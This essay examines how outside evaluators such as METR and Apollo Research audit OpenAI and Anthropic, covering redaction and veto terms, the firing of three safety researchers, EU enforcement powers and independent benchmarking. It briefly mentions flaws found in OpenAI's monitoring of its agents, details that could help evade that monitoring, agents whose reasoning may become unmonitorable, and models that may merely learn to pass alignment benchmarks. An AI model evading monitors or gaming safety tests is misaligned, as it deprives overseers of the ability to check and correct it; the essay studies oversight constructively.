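METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for their test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The details could help someone evade OpenAI's monitoring, which is a good reason to keep them private but doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't tell readers that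 something was missing. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Delay and withdrawal

The monitoring exercise ended on 11 August 2026, and the summary came out on 22 October. A delay like this gives a developer time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers learn about them. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. However, if a report warning against releasing a model appears two months after the release, readers learn about the disagreement too late to act on it.

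Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could withdraw silently, for any reason, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. But the companies that stayed had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

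In financial auditing, by contrast, a company listed in the United States that changes its auditor must disclose the change publicly and describe any significant disagreements with the old auditor over roughly the previous two years. The old auditor must also state whether it agrees with the company's description. Investors can treat the change itself as a warning.

METR is unusually frank about why it offered the silent exit. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

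METR stands by its conclusions. Good editors routinely leave out weak and marginal claims, but doing so biases a report if its authors are stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because readers can't learn from the report which company monitors its agents least well, even if METR could tell.

### The terms of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

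Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions in its place.

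These rights don't extend to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the third. Second-tier evaluators get less access but may also publish without approval. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. A SecureBio review with no serious criticism is weaker evidence than a similar review from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved serious criticism.

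Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first it named was the consulting company Accenture, which it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. There is a precedent in accounting, where US law has since 2002 barred the auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting.

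OpenAI's November terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, let its assessors publish independently but allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for delays. The most detailed terms come from Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

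Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers might not learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

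The other agreements limit disagreement through their scope, because an auditor can't report a disagreement about something it couldn't examine, however generous the publication terms. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

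| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the auditor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Block conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information; redact that information | That a redaction was highly relevant, if METR thinks it was |
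| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Redact the public summary | Nothing about the redactions unless OpenAI agrees |
| Anthropic's first tier | Refuse to approve publication | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Require redactions | That it disputes a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Request redactions; decline to confirm what staff said | How either one limits its conclusions |

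### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Auditors get much of their information from a developer's staff, so the rules for staff also affect what auditors can publish. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

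Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

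Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang's case seems to have had less to do with auditors. She said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

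OpenAI says the three employees it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR, via KJZZ, 2026). METR declined to comment.

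The two accounts conflict over OpenAI's motives, but both could be partly true about what happened. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share something without permission. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here, because OpenAI hasn't published what it believes the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors if they don't know which conversations are safe.

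The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

According to Boise State Public Radio, the November agreements let Apollo talk freely to employees on a pre-approved list, but if anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This helps employees avoid breaking a rule by accident, but it also prevents those who aren't on the list from raising a concern with Apollo privately. The three researchers consider the new terms a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

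### What European law requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code asks signatories to pass on outside evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so these private agreements determine much of what the regulator reads.

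Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing institute AVERI, argues that rules of this kind require security and privacy without specifying how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to require deep access through secure technology, which she describes as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties under this part of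 the Act took effect on 2 August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission use these powers and impose the fines from 2 August 2026.

An expert appointed under Article 92 wouldn't need the developer's goodwill, and the developer couldn't withdraw silently. This makes it harder for a developer to hide a disagreement from the regulator. The public might still learn little about it, because the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

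In the United States, investigations may also make information public. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

### Should outsiders run every benchmark that developers report?

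Under a more radical proposal, developers would stop publishing their own benchmark scores, and an outside body would run every test they quote. That body would choose the harness, the budget and the rules for counting cheats and refusals, and would publish the results whether or not the developer liked them.

Crash tests are the closest precedent. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, but the government bases its star ratings on separate crash tests, generally using ordinary cars obtained from dealers. An AI evaluator who tests a model through a customer account gets the same protection against specially prepared versions. If the score in Meta's Llama 4 announcement had come from such a test, it would have been for the model that readers could actually use.

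Crash tests are a worse guide to dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. A car can't hurt the public while it is still a design, but an AI company may use a powerful model internally for months. The company also can't recall a model once it has published the weights. The evaluator would need access before release, which again raises the questions of confidentiality and approval.

Financial auditing is a precedent for a weaker version of the proposal. A company prepares its own accounts, and the auditor checks them and publishes an opinion that the company can't edit. Under a similar arrangement, AI developers would keep running their own tests, which they need to do throughout training anyway. Auditors would check the logs and settings, rerun a sample and report any disagreement. This would take much less work than rerunning every test, and developers could still use the harness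 that suits their model best.

The benefits of using a single outside evaluator would vary between benchmarks. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA-Diamond found no statistically significant overstatement, so handing over that test would probably change little. A single evaluator would make models much easier to compare on agentic benchmarks, where harnesses and budgets can move scores by ten points or more. But a developer could fairly complain if the common harness suited a competitor's model better.

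Developers' main argument for voluntary, confidential review is that they will share more if they control what happens to the information. METR partly agrees, saying that developers should be able to give outsiders technical details in confidence and that it supports trying out new kinds of evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. The *Frontier Risk Report* is some evidence for this view, since four competing companies shared raw reasoning and internal data under terms that let them leave.

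However, confidentiality doesn't require a veto. Under its October terms, Anthropic gave METR far more access than outside evaluators ordinarily get and gave up the right to block METR's findings. The terms protect trade secrets through redactions, which METR can challenge. So at least one leading developer thinks it can share sensitive information without controlling the auditor's conclusions. It is less clear whether a company with worse results would volunteer for the same terms.

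An official set of tests could also be premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. An outside body running the same benchmark would get the same good result.

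Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence itself, because researchers can't develop standards while relying on judgements they can't inspect. The argument applies to auditors as well as developers, since auditors also base some conclusions on confidential evidence.
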